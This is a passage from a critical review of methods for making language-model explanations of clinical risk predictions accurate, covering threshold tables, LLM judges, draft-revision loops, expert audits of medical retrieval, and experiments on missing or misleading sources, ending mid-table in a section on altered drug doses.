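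Part of the mismatch arises because NEURON compares a day's lowest reading with a threshold meant for a single reading. The 91% oxygen threshold comes from NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospital staff calculate from one set of observations. If a patient had a 5% chance of reading 91% or below at each hourly check, independently of the other checks, the chance of at least one such reading in 24 hours would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Real readings are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but a day's minimum will still cross the threshold far more often than a single reading.

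The thresholds also come from very different patients. The blood urea nitrogen threshold comes from a study of deaths in heart failure, which fits, but the age threshold comes from a study of pneumonia, and the heart-rate threshold from patients who later had a cardiac arrest in the hospital. The threshold for INR, another measure of clotting, comes from research on bleeding among elderly Japanese patients taking warfarin. Like an average, a threshold has a reference class, and citing its source does not show that the patient belongs to that class.

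Urine output poses a more basic problem, because its threshold depends on the patient's weight, which is not among the predictor's 18 inputs. The threshold is less than 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours, whereas the predictor's input appears to be a total volume for the first day. A total of 900 mL would be too low for someone who weighs 80 kg, whose threshold works out to 960 mL a day, but acceptable for someone who weighs 70 kg, whose threshold is 840 mL.

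A developer could avoid the contradiction between thresholds and averages by naming both standards. For example, an explanation could state that a saturation of 90% is below the cut-off of 91% but about average for intensive care patients with heart failure. The developer could generate this sentence without a language model, because it contains only two comparisons.

### What the judge rewarded

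Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text, to rate both the narratives and a plain text version of the SHAP values from 0 to 1 on four criteria. They have not yet asked clinicians to rate the explanations, whereas two people checked the text in the emergency department study.

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
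| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Faithfulness here means that the text reflects what the predictor used and contains no invented causes. Faithfulness accounts for less than 1% of the narratives' overall advantage, and the confidence interval for the narratives' faithfulness score lies entirely within the one for the SHAP text. Sensemaking accounts for 52% of the advantage. Its definition includes "constructing an interpretive narrative," which a list of SHAP values doesn't do, so the list was bound to score lower on that criterion.

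The scores come from 30 runs with the same patient data and retrieved evidence, so all 30 seem to concern a single hospital stay. The narrow confidence intervals show only that rewriting the same explanation leads to similar scores. The experiment also included no narrative written without retrieval, so it cannot show what the retrieved material contributed.

The result also depends on the language model. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote the scored narratives. When the researchers tried a smaller one, gemma3:4b, some of its explanations stated that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and blood pressure. The data marked both as not given, and the prompt explained the marking. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that the mix of notes, medical knowledge and SHAP values was too much for a small model. The threshold table may have contributed,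 because its entries for both drugs appear in every patient's prompt, although only about 5% of the patients received each one.

### A comparison with and without retrieval

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis*, Giarmatzis, Horst and colleagues (2026) used a predictor that distinguishes patients with an ankle fracture from healthy people by the forces between their feet and the ground. It is right 91.3% of the time. GPT-5 then explained the result and proposed a rehabilitation plan, either with or without material from 24 research articles, a comparison that is missing for NEURON.

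Another language model extracted short findings from each article and gave each finding a confidence score. The search ranked findings by similarity to the query (weighted 60%) and confidence (40%), and added at most 20 of them to the prompt. It ran the same five queries for every patient, such as "ankle fracture functional recovery outcomes," so GPT-5 should have received the same findings about ankle fractures each time. The prompt also included the true diagnosis and whether the predictor had identified it, so GPT-5 never had to explain a prediction without knowing whether it was correct.

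Two physical therapists, each with more than 15 years of experience, rated explanations for five patients without knowing which ones used retrieval. On a five-point scale, retrieval raised the average score for completeness by 0.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.39) and for clinical benefit by 0.60 (0.04 to 1.16). Scores for relevance and clarity each rose by 0.30 and accuracy by 0.10, but these three increases could easily be due to chance.

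The two larger gains are uncertain too. Their p-values, 0.049 for completeness and 0.047 for clinical benefit, are just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If retrieval made no difference, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time, and a standard correction for multiple tests would leave neither gain significant. The analysis also treated the 20 ratings of each version as independent, although they came from two raters and concerned only five patients.

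One example suggests why the therapists may have preferred the version with retrieval. For a 23-year-old woman, GPT-5 on its own recommended balance drills on increasingly unstable surfaces. With retrieval, it divided her recovery into phases by week and allowed jumping exercises once the forces under her two feet were more than 90% symmetrical. The second plan is easier to follow, but Giarmatzis and colleagues do not report whether the 90% and the week numbers came from the articles. Therapists would probably rate a plan with such figures as more beneficial and complete whether the figures were well supported or invented. Their accuracy ratings should differ between those two cases, but these hardly changed with retrieval.

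### HepDecide: guideline reports without an evaluation

HepDecide (Tokatlı, 2026) is meant to help doctors who are not liver specialists decide whether to refer a patient with abnormal liver tests. To build a report, the software takes the five inputs with the largest SHAP values and marks each as above, within or below its normal range. A search then adds the two best-matching passages, of 800 characters each, from a collection of liver guidelines and other reference material. Together the passages come to roughly 250 words, which is little room for guidance on five findings. Expert audits are needed to measure how often a search like this returns relevant passages.

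During development, three liver specialists rated the reports and automatic measures scored the text. The records of both evaluations are lost, and Tokatlı withdrew the results, so the published paper makes no claim about the quality of the text or the rate of invented statements. HepDecide is therefore evidence about how to design such a system, but not about whether the design works.

Tokatlı reanalyzed the predictors. The original submission reported an AUC of 0.98 for cirrhosis, from a separate set of records with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. The new analysis kept the test patients out of the training data, and the AUC was 0.81. FIB-4, a simple formula doctors already use, reached 0.92 on the same patients. Only five of the 121 test patients had cirrhosis, so it is not certain that FIB-4 is better.

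Another HepDecide predictor, for steatohepatitis (an inflamed fatty liver), labeled every test patient as positive at the standard cut-off. A report could therefore quote the guideline accurately while explaining a result that doesn't distinguish one patient from another.

The paper also shows how a sound guideline passage could mislead. In one example, an obese 52-year-old man with otherwise normal laboratory values received a liver cancer severity score of 16.9%. Tokatlı warns that this is not the probability that he has cancer, because the underlying data concern one-year survival among people who already had it. If the search returned a passage on detecting liver cancer, the passage would be correct but would suggest the wrong meaning for the score.

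### Restricting what the language model receives or writes

Some developers try to prevent unsupported claims by giving the language model no reference documents. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) predicts which patients will have poorly controlled pain after abdominal surgery. Its language model receives only the patient's values, the predicted probability and the contribution of each input. The model cannot misquote a guideline it isn't given, but it can still add medical claims from its training. The abstract reports results for the predictors and the contributions, but none for the quality of the text.

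The explanation then depends entirely on the contributions, and the method for estimating them can create impossible patients. Wang and colleagues replace one input at a time with a value from another patient and measure how much the prediction changes. Their inputs include pain at four hours, pain at eight hours, the change between the two, and their average. If a patient's pain fell from 6 to 4, the change is −2 and the average is 5. If only the eight-hour score is replaced with an 8, the pain now rises from 6 to 8, but the recorded change is still −2 and the average is still 5. The predictor's response to this impossible patient affects the estimated contributions and therefore the explanation.

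Code can also write the numbers, as it does in NEURON. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report how many errors this prevented. The gain is probably small for copied figures, because Gemini rarely miscopied them in the Data Commons experiment. It could be larger for words such as "abnormal" or "raised," which require a comparison that code performs reliably.

However, the code itself can be wrong. HepDecide's reports can include APRI, a liver score with the formula

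APRI = 100 × (AST / upper limit of normal AST) / platelet count

where AST is a liver enzyme and the platelet count is in billions per liter. With an AST of 40, an upper limit of 40 and a platelet count of 200, the score is 100 × 1 / 200 = 0.5, which is below the usual cut-off of 1. Tokatlı found that the archived code returned 500 for these values, because it handled the units of the platelet count inconsistently. Comparing the text with the prompt would not reveal the error.

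### Sending drafts back for correction

A developer can also let the language model write freely and then have it correct its mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 narratives about five predictors, including ones for diabetes and stroke. Each narrative was supposed to explain the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. As in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' work, a language model extracted each input's rank, direction and value, and code compared them with the SHAP table. If anything differed, the writing model received a list of the errors and revised its draft.

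He and Martens tested this basic version against four others. Some added a critic that explained how to fix each error. Code wrote the critic's instructions, and in some versions a language model then condensed them. Some also added an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better. The table gives the number of narratives with at least one detected error, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role that required a language model.

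| Feedback to the writing model | First draft | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Errors and instructions (language model) | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Errors and instructions (code) | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Errors, instructions (language model) and advice on flow | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Errors, instructions (code) and advice on flow | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The drop from 30 to 3 is the clearest measured gain among these stricter designs, but the starting point was unusually poor because the researchers deliberately chose the worst of four sets of drafts. Even in that set, 99% of the values, 96% of the directions and 90% of the rankings were correct. Some of the direction errors occurred because the writing model reversed a surprising result. For one student, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing an exam, but the draft described it as a disadvantage.

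One narrative that passed this check suggests that a football team's 22 fouls probably reflected poor discipline, a claim that can't be verified from SHAP values. The scoring also counts a value as correct if the narrative omits it, so a draft can pass by replacing a wrong number with "many." Revising drafts this way can make a narrative agree better with the SHAP values, but it does not remove unsupported medical or causal claims.

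The advice on flow undid most of the improvement. It encouraged the writing model to group similar inputs, which disturbed their order of importance, and sometimes to reverse an effect to match common sense. With another language model, Mistral Medium 3.1, one of the versions with this advice ended with 47 faulty narratives out of 100. The agent that gave the advice had only the task of making the text smoother, and its suggestions made sense for that purpose.

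### Why LLM judges are weak on numbers

He and Martens' results also show that measurements made with a language model can be unreliable. When different models extracted the rankings from the same 100 first drafts, the measured accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%. Repeated runs of Llama 3.3 70B alone gave figures between 83% and 87.5%. Much of this unreliability came from vague wording. If a narrative describes one effect as "slight" and another as "minor," even a careful human reader may not know which is larger.

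He and Martens had five models extract the information and took a majority vote, which helped only partly. In the versions that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other roles, 18 extraction mistakes remained, and all five models were wrong in four of them. Voting removes errors that models make at random, but not errors that most of the models make because a sentence is ambiguous.

These models had a narrower task than the judge that scored NEURON, because they reported specific items and code did the comparing. NEURON's judge had to read a whole explanation and rate its faithfulness with a single number. Doing this properly requires finding every figure in the text, locating the matching figure in the evidence, comparing the two, and deciding how much each mismatch matters. Language models make mistakes at several of these steps when they write, and nothing suggests that they avoid them when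 they judge. A wrong digit also leaves a sentence just as fluent, so a judge that responds to the general impression is unlikely to lower its score.

A single score may not reveal a serious error, even if the judge catches every error. Suppose an explanation contains 12 facts, one of which is a drug the patient never received, an error that could harm the patient. A judge that deducts points in exact proportion would still give a high score of 11/12, or 0.92. In NEURON's evaluation, the faithfulness score for the narratives had a standard deviation of 0.138 from run to run, so a deduction of 0.08 would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

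Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose a different model as the judge so that no model would score its own writing, but they acknowledge that the scores may still depend on which judge they used. When scoring the text's coherence, a failure of the judge could go unnoticed, because if the software could not read a number in the judge's response, it substituted a score based on the length of the text and certain keywords.

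It is better to check copied figures, directions and ranks with code, and to write narratives that make this easy. In He and Martens' basic version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its narratives somewhat easier to check by adding phrases such as "second most impactful factor," which made the order clearer. Such phrases also make the prose more mechanical. An LLM judge is more useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether one paragraph contradicts another.

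### Answers that nobody rewrites

The strictest design in this group does not let a language model write clinical answers. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for patients waiting for a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. Software compares the patient's message with a list of questions that clinicians have approved, about 4,000 for tooth extraction and 1,600 for gastroscopy. If one is similar enough, the patient receives the stored answer word for word. Otherwise the software treats the message as small talk, and a small language model replies.

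In a test with 400 messages, half of them clinical, the best version that ran on a local computer sorted 98.3% correctly. The test measured only whether the software recognized a clinical question, so it would count a success even if a patient asked about fasting and received the stored answer about painkillers. Language models had drafted the messages for specialists to review, and real patients may phrase their questions less clearly.

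Three of the 200 clinical questions went to the small language model by mistake. One was about what to do for numbness in the tongue or lips, which can be a sign of nerve damage after a tooth extraction. The design makes such failures more likely for unusual questions, because the same similarity score determines both whether a message is clinical and whether an approved answer exists. The system will treat a clinical question unlike any on the list as small talk and send it to the only component that can invent an answer. Sato and colleagues could avoid this by sending any doubtful message to staff.

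Fixed answers work best for questions that many patients share, but a similar approach could cover much of a personal explanation. Suppose each of NEURON's 18 inputs can be normal or abnormal and can raise or lower the prediction. A patient could then have any of about 69 billion combinations, far too many to write an explanation for each in advance. But describing each input separately would require only 18 × 4 = 72 sentences. A clinician could approve all of them, and code could insert the patient's numbers.

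The result would be accurate wherever the data and thresholds were, but it would read like a list. It could not include the connections a clinician might value most, such as a possible common cause in the kidneys for high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output. Only the language model can write that part flexibly, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the most trouble controlling that part. A reasonable compromise would be to use code to state the facts, keep the language model's interpretation in a separate, clearly labeled paragraph, and check the text after the last stylistic edit. He and Martens gave the writing model corrections and advice on flow at the same time, so a revision could fix one error and introduce another, with no later step to correct it.

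## Expert audit: how document retrieval fails in medicine

A system such as HepDecide, which searches liver guidelines, can ground an explanation only if the search returns passages relevant to the patient. Most medical studies of such systems score only the final text, not the search. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check every stage, from the retrieved passages to the finished answers. The experts checked answers to medical questions rather than explanations of predictions, but the retrieval worked the same way.

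Kim and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had sent to physicians online and 100 long case descriptions in the style of the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered all 200 with and without retrieval. A biomedical search engine called MedCPT retrieved 16 passages per question from a corpus that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The researchers chose these components after surveying 29 papers, so the audit describes ordinary practice.

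Each question had a reference answer and a list of about ten "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer needs. These lists already existed for the patient questions, and the researchers had GPT-4o extract the statements for the exam-style cases from their reference answers. The experts compared each of the 1,925 statements with each of the 16 passages for its question, making 30,800 judgments. Further judgments about citations, accuracy and completeness brought the total to 80,502.

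Suppose, for example, that 4 of the 16 passages retrieved for a question support at least one must-have statement. The precision of the search is then 4/16, or 25%. If those four passages together support three of the ten must-have statements, coverage is 30%. If the language model then cites five passages and two of them are relevant, the precision of its selection is 2/5, or 40%. Its recall, the share of the relevant passages that it cites, is 2/4, or 50%.

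### What the search returned

The real figures were close to the invented ones.

| | Patient questions | Exam-style cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The experts counted a passage as relevant even if it only partly supported a must-have statement, which raised the 22% figure. They counted useful background as irrelevant if it supported no such statement, which lowered the figure. Their agreement on these judgments was 0.76 on a measure similar to kappa.

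Systems that retrieve only one or two passages would have fared worse. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patient questions and 82% of exam-style cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rate for exam cases to their dense medical history and symptoms. MedCPT turns the whole case into a single list of numbers, so it can retrieve a passage that matches an incidental detail but doesn't help answer the question.

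### Which passages the models cited

GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.2 and 1.6. Precision was therefore 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, and recall was 49% and 27%. Citing passages at random would have given a precision of about 22%, so both models selected relevant passages better than chance. These figures cover only the passages the models cited, which may differ from the passages that influenced their answers.

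Ten percent of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's matched none of the retrieved passages. The researchers searched online for these unmatched references and could not verify 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's, many of which had invented titles or authors. About 29% of all Llama's references were therefore untraceable, even though its prompt contained 16 real passages. A program could easily delete references that are not among the retrieved passages, but the claims they were attached to would remain.

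### How poor retrieval reaches the text

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and by 1.9 points for Llama. Because answers averaged about 20 statements, a small rise in false statements can add errors to many answers.

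On 200 questions, these drops amount to 12 answers for GPT-4o and two for Llama. Treating the answers with and without retrieval as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of 3. Comparing answers question by question might narrow that interval. The experts also agreed less about accuracy (0.51) than about anything else they judged. The audit is good evidence that standard retrieval failed to make these two models more accurate, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate.

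Accuracy also depended on what a statement cited.

| Reference attached to the statement | GPT-4o: correct | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

Llama's error rate was 14.5% when it cited an irrelevant passage and 6.2% when it cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 4.8% and 2.9%. Part of each gap may exist because questions for which a search finds nothing useful are also harder to answer.

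That objection applies less to the completeness results, because answers with and without retrieval were judged against the same must-have statements. The table shows how many of those statements the answers included.

| Where the must-have statement appeared | GPT-4o: without → with retrieval | Llama: without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
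| Only in passages the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| In no retrieved passage | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found a fact and the model cited the passage. But about two-thirds of the must-have statements had no supporting passage (bottom row). Llama left out some of these that it had included when it answered from memory. GPT-4o still included 62% of the unsupported statements. Many of those were presumably true, but they appeared without a source in answers full of references.

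### Correct numbers from the wrong context

Kim and colleagues also examined answers that became less accurate with retrieval. One question gave a level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin. GPT-4o classified this as normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not fit the circumstances in the question. In another case, a patient asked for the safest amount of the painkiller Advil to take at one time, and GPT-4o answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used that dose, but for other purposes.

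Other errors were easier to spot. Llama described the comic-book villain Poison Ivy when asked whether poison ivy is contagious. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season instead of the length of the illness.

The prolactin error is the most worrying for explanations of predictions, because a program that checked the answer against its sources would find the 25 there and accept it. NEURON's threshold table has the same risk, since the cut-offs it uses for people with heart failure come from pneumonia patients and others.

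### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes. One was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the language model reads them. When GPT-4o did the filtering without special training, about 70% of the passages it kept were relevant, but it discarded two-thirds of the relevant ones. A version of Llama trained on the experts' judgments kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

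The other fix was to have the language model answer the question from memory first, then use that answer as the search query. This can help because a draft answer usually names the disease, which a case description may never do. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, the change raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, although the trained filter, not the experts, judged relevance.

The researchers then tried both repairs together on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows Llama's accuracy when the search returned 32 passages.

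| Benchmark | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 12 points on MedMCQA compares the repaired system with no retrieval, and standard retrieval alone accounts for 9.2 of those points. The repairs mattered more on MedQA, where they turned a loss into a gain, which reached 9 points with 16 passages. On MMLU-Pro, the gain of 1.1 points was not statistically significant.

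GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three benchmarks, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the search engine with BM25, which matches words instead of meanings, and with a newer embedding model, but neither was consistently best across the benchmarks. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't show whether the repairs reduced the number of unsupported claims in written answers.

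### Evidence that retrieval helps

Many studies have reached the opposite conclusion. A meta-analysis cited in *RAG-X* (2026) found that retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). An increase of that size would raise the share of questions a model answers correctly from 70% to about 76%, or from 90% to about 92%.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) make the most careful recent case for retrieval in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer. Each model answered with and without passages from the guideline. The search placed the right passage among its top five results for 92% of the reference material. According to an LLM judge, the share of answers with an invented or contradicted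 claim fell from 42% to 4% with the passages, and average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

Vollmer and colleagues intended three surgeons to rate the answers without knowing which had used the guideline. But the surgeons could tell in 98.5% of cases, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations. The LLM judge may share that bias, since the researchers validated it against the same surgeons. The measurement of search success is more reliable, because software computed it from the logs.

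*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, 17 of which used retrieval alone. In one, adding a single European guideline on acute heart disease raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1%. The reviewers judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias and thought the studies differed too much to average. The same doubt about averaging applies to the pooled figure of 1.35, which is hard to interpret if the true effect ranges from harmful to very large.

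### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the corpus. Vollmer and colleagues asked only questions answered in the 156 pages they searched, while Kim and colleagues searched millions of documents for answers that might not be there. The 92% and 33% don't measure quite the same thing, since finding the right passage is easier than covering every essential statement, but that alone doesn't explain so wide a gap. A corpus can also fit the questions too well. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 52% to 66%, but warns that the benchmark's developers knew what kinds of questions to expect and could choose material to match.

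The search method can determine whether retrieval raises or lowers accuracy, even when the language model stays the same. In a study of sleep medicine that Patel and colleagues describe, retrieval first lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 7.1%. After the researchers split the documents along their tables of contents and combined word matching with embeddings, retrieval raised accuracy by 6.1% instead.

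Retrieval helps less with exam questions, because they usually require combining findings rather than recalling a fact. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) gives this as one reason why textbook passages did not significantly improve two small models. By contrast, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. Retrieval consistently helped with this task, as one would expect when the answer depends on particular studies.

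Strong models also tend to gain less accuracy from retrieval. In the mouth cancer experiment, three weaker models improved by 0.72 to 0.94 points, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.36) and GPT-5 (0.30) were not statistically significant. Patel and colleagues similarly found a study in which reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, gained little or nothing. But DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 94.7% with the heart guideline, which contains a committee's recommendations that a model can't work out by reasoning alone.

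The effect of retrieval also depends on which outcome is measured. GPT-5 barely became more accurate with the mouth cancer guideline, but its share of answers with an invented or contradicted claim fell from 28% to 4%. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline, so this measure favors the version of the model that could read the guideline. In an earlier round, the surgeons found such claims in only 1.3% of answers from Mistral Small without the guideline, while the judge later put that model's rate at 36%. These results are therefore more reliable evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

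### Do newer models use their sources better?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, so the audit's error rates should not be applied to current models. The nearest replication, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), tested five models of the same generation, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, and on multiple-choice questions it lowered the average accuracy of each of the three smaller models. Passages from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, often did about as well as passages from PubMed. Either the models made little use of the passages or the questions did not require them.

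To test how well models use evidence, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions for which an LLM judge considered the retrieved passages sufficient. Word-matching search raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 41% to 66% but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, every model scored 35% or less. The possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score about 33%. The models did little better than that without retrieval, so this is a poor test of how well they use evidence.

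*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models under better conditions. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from four current guidelines, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. To search the guidelines, a language model read summaries of their sections and chose the relevant sections, which worked better than embeddings or word matching.

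Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, so it almost never invented quotations. But an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5-mini, the best model. Most of the missing support was in the sections the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4.

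Zhang and colleagues did not test the models without retrieval or check whether the claims were true. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) does address accuracy, and ranks OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it compares whole products, so the advantage may not come from retrieval. None of these studies repeats Kim and colleagues' full audit on the strongest models of late 2026.

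### From medical questions to risk factors

Finding passages to explain predictions is an easier search problem than the one Kim and colleagues faced, because a predictor has a fixed list of inputs, while patients can ask anything. NEURON has 18 inputs, and if each can be high or low, 36 queries cover every single-factor explanation. With five passages per query, experts could judge all 180 passages before the system explained its first prediction, and add a passage wherever the corpus had none for a query.

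This works only if the software searches for one risk factor at a time. A query that lists all of a patient's risk factors resembles an exam-style case, and only 15% of passages were relevant for questions of that kind. HepDecide also retrieves only two passages for five findings, so if each passage deals with one finding, it can cover at most 40% of them. Separate searches, however, are unlikely to find a passage about how two risk factors interact, so a sentence that links frequent emergency visits to a fast heart rate would need its own source.

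Filtering by topic alone would not be enough, because a passage about the relevant blood test can still give a cut-off meant for different patients, as in the prolactin case. Developers of a small corpus could label each passage with the population and setting it applies to, then use code to exclude passages that do not fit the patient.

Rewriting the query is riskier for explanations than for exam questions. If the language model guesses in its draft that a patient's repeated visits were due to failed outpatient treatment, the rewritten query will probably retrieve passages about failed outpatient treatment. The guess then has a real reference, although nothing in the patient's record or the predictor's output supports it. A safer query would contain only the names and values of the inputs with the largest SHAP values.

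In the mouth cancer experiment, the search found the right passage for each risk factor 92% of the time. At that rate, if failures are independent, the chance of finding all five passages for an explanation with five risk factors is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. About a third of such explanations would lack a source for at least one factor.

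## Experiments with missing, conflicting and outdated sources

In their audit, Kim and colleagues recorded the failures that occurred with an ordinary search. Other researchers deliberately remove, alter or replace a source and compare the resulting texts, which makes it easier to tell what caused an error.

### When the prompt lacks the answer

A wrong answer can mean that the prompt lacked the necessary facts or that the language model misused them. To separate these causes, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the material in a prompt as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a guideline with an outdated threshold can still be sufficient. Material on the right topic is not always sufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in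 Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the material sufficient.

Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 difficult questions that people had labeled by this definition. The material was insufficient for 52 of the questions.

| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
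| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Even with enough material to answer, the models were wrong on 3% to 25% of the questions. Retrieval also made them less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, because retrieval made more questions answerable, but Joren and colleagues suspect that extra text of any kind makes a model more confident.

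The simplest safeguard, declining whenever the material is insufficient, would discard many correct answers. On larger sets of questions, the stronger models correctly answered about 35% to 62% of those with insufficient material, either from memory or by guessing between a few options. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict errors, and declined only when the predicted risk was high. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%, although in one case adding the label was no better than using confidence alone.

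For clinical explanations, the simple rule is more attractive, because a clinician cannot tell a correctly remembered figure from an invented one.

Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to say "I don't know" when it lacked an answer, but it declined to answer less often after training. They used 2,000 examples, 400 of which had "I don't know" as the answer. On questions that required several steps, the share the model declined fell from 11.8% to about 1% to 2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to about 75%. When it was trained on the same examples without any "I don't know" answers, it declined none of the questions. Further training seems to have taught the model mainly to answer, and the 400 examples offset very little of that.

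Newer models respond to retrieval differently. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions that models should decline because the answers come from web pages published after a cut-off date. With retrieval, GPT-5 mini declined 70.3% of these questions, up from 43.0% without it, and Gemini 3 Flash declined 71.3%, up from 3.7%. Both models still attempted more than 95% of the answerable questions.

When the models could search repeatedly, they declined less often (52.7% for GPT-5 mini and 66.7% for Gemini 3 Flash), perhaps because repeated searches turn up more text that looks relevant. Models also sometimes disputed a question's premise instead of stating that they lacked the answer. They did this in 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with a single search. In a clinical explanation, the same error would turn "no return rate was available" into "this group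 has no raised return rate."

Explanations are harder to handle than these tests because the prompt usually contains some of the sources they need. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier studies score one answer per question, whereas a model given a partly covered question must answer some parts and admit that it doesn't know others. If the prompt has sources for four of a patient's five main risk factors, a model that declines to explain the prediction leaves four good sources unused, while a model that writes fluently about all five hides the fact that the fifth has no source.

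*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructing small models to abstain worked well when the answer was missing from their sources but not when the sources gave a false one. The test used 1,000 questions with five passages each. In the misleading version, one passage gave a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one, and the other four contained no answer. The failure is unsurprising, because a model that has not already learned the answer cannot tell the altered passage from a sound one.

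### Altered drug doses

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models use a document when they may already have learned the answer. The researchers asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that contained either the true answer or an altered one. For the 249 questions about drug doses, they altered the answer by multiplying the dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. The table covers the cases where only one source was right, either the document or the model's answer without it.

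| | Only the document was right | Only the model's own answer was right |
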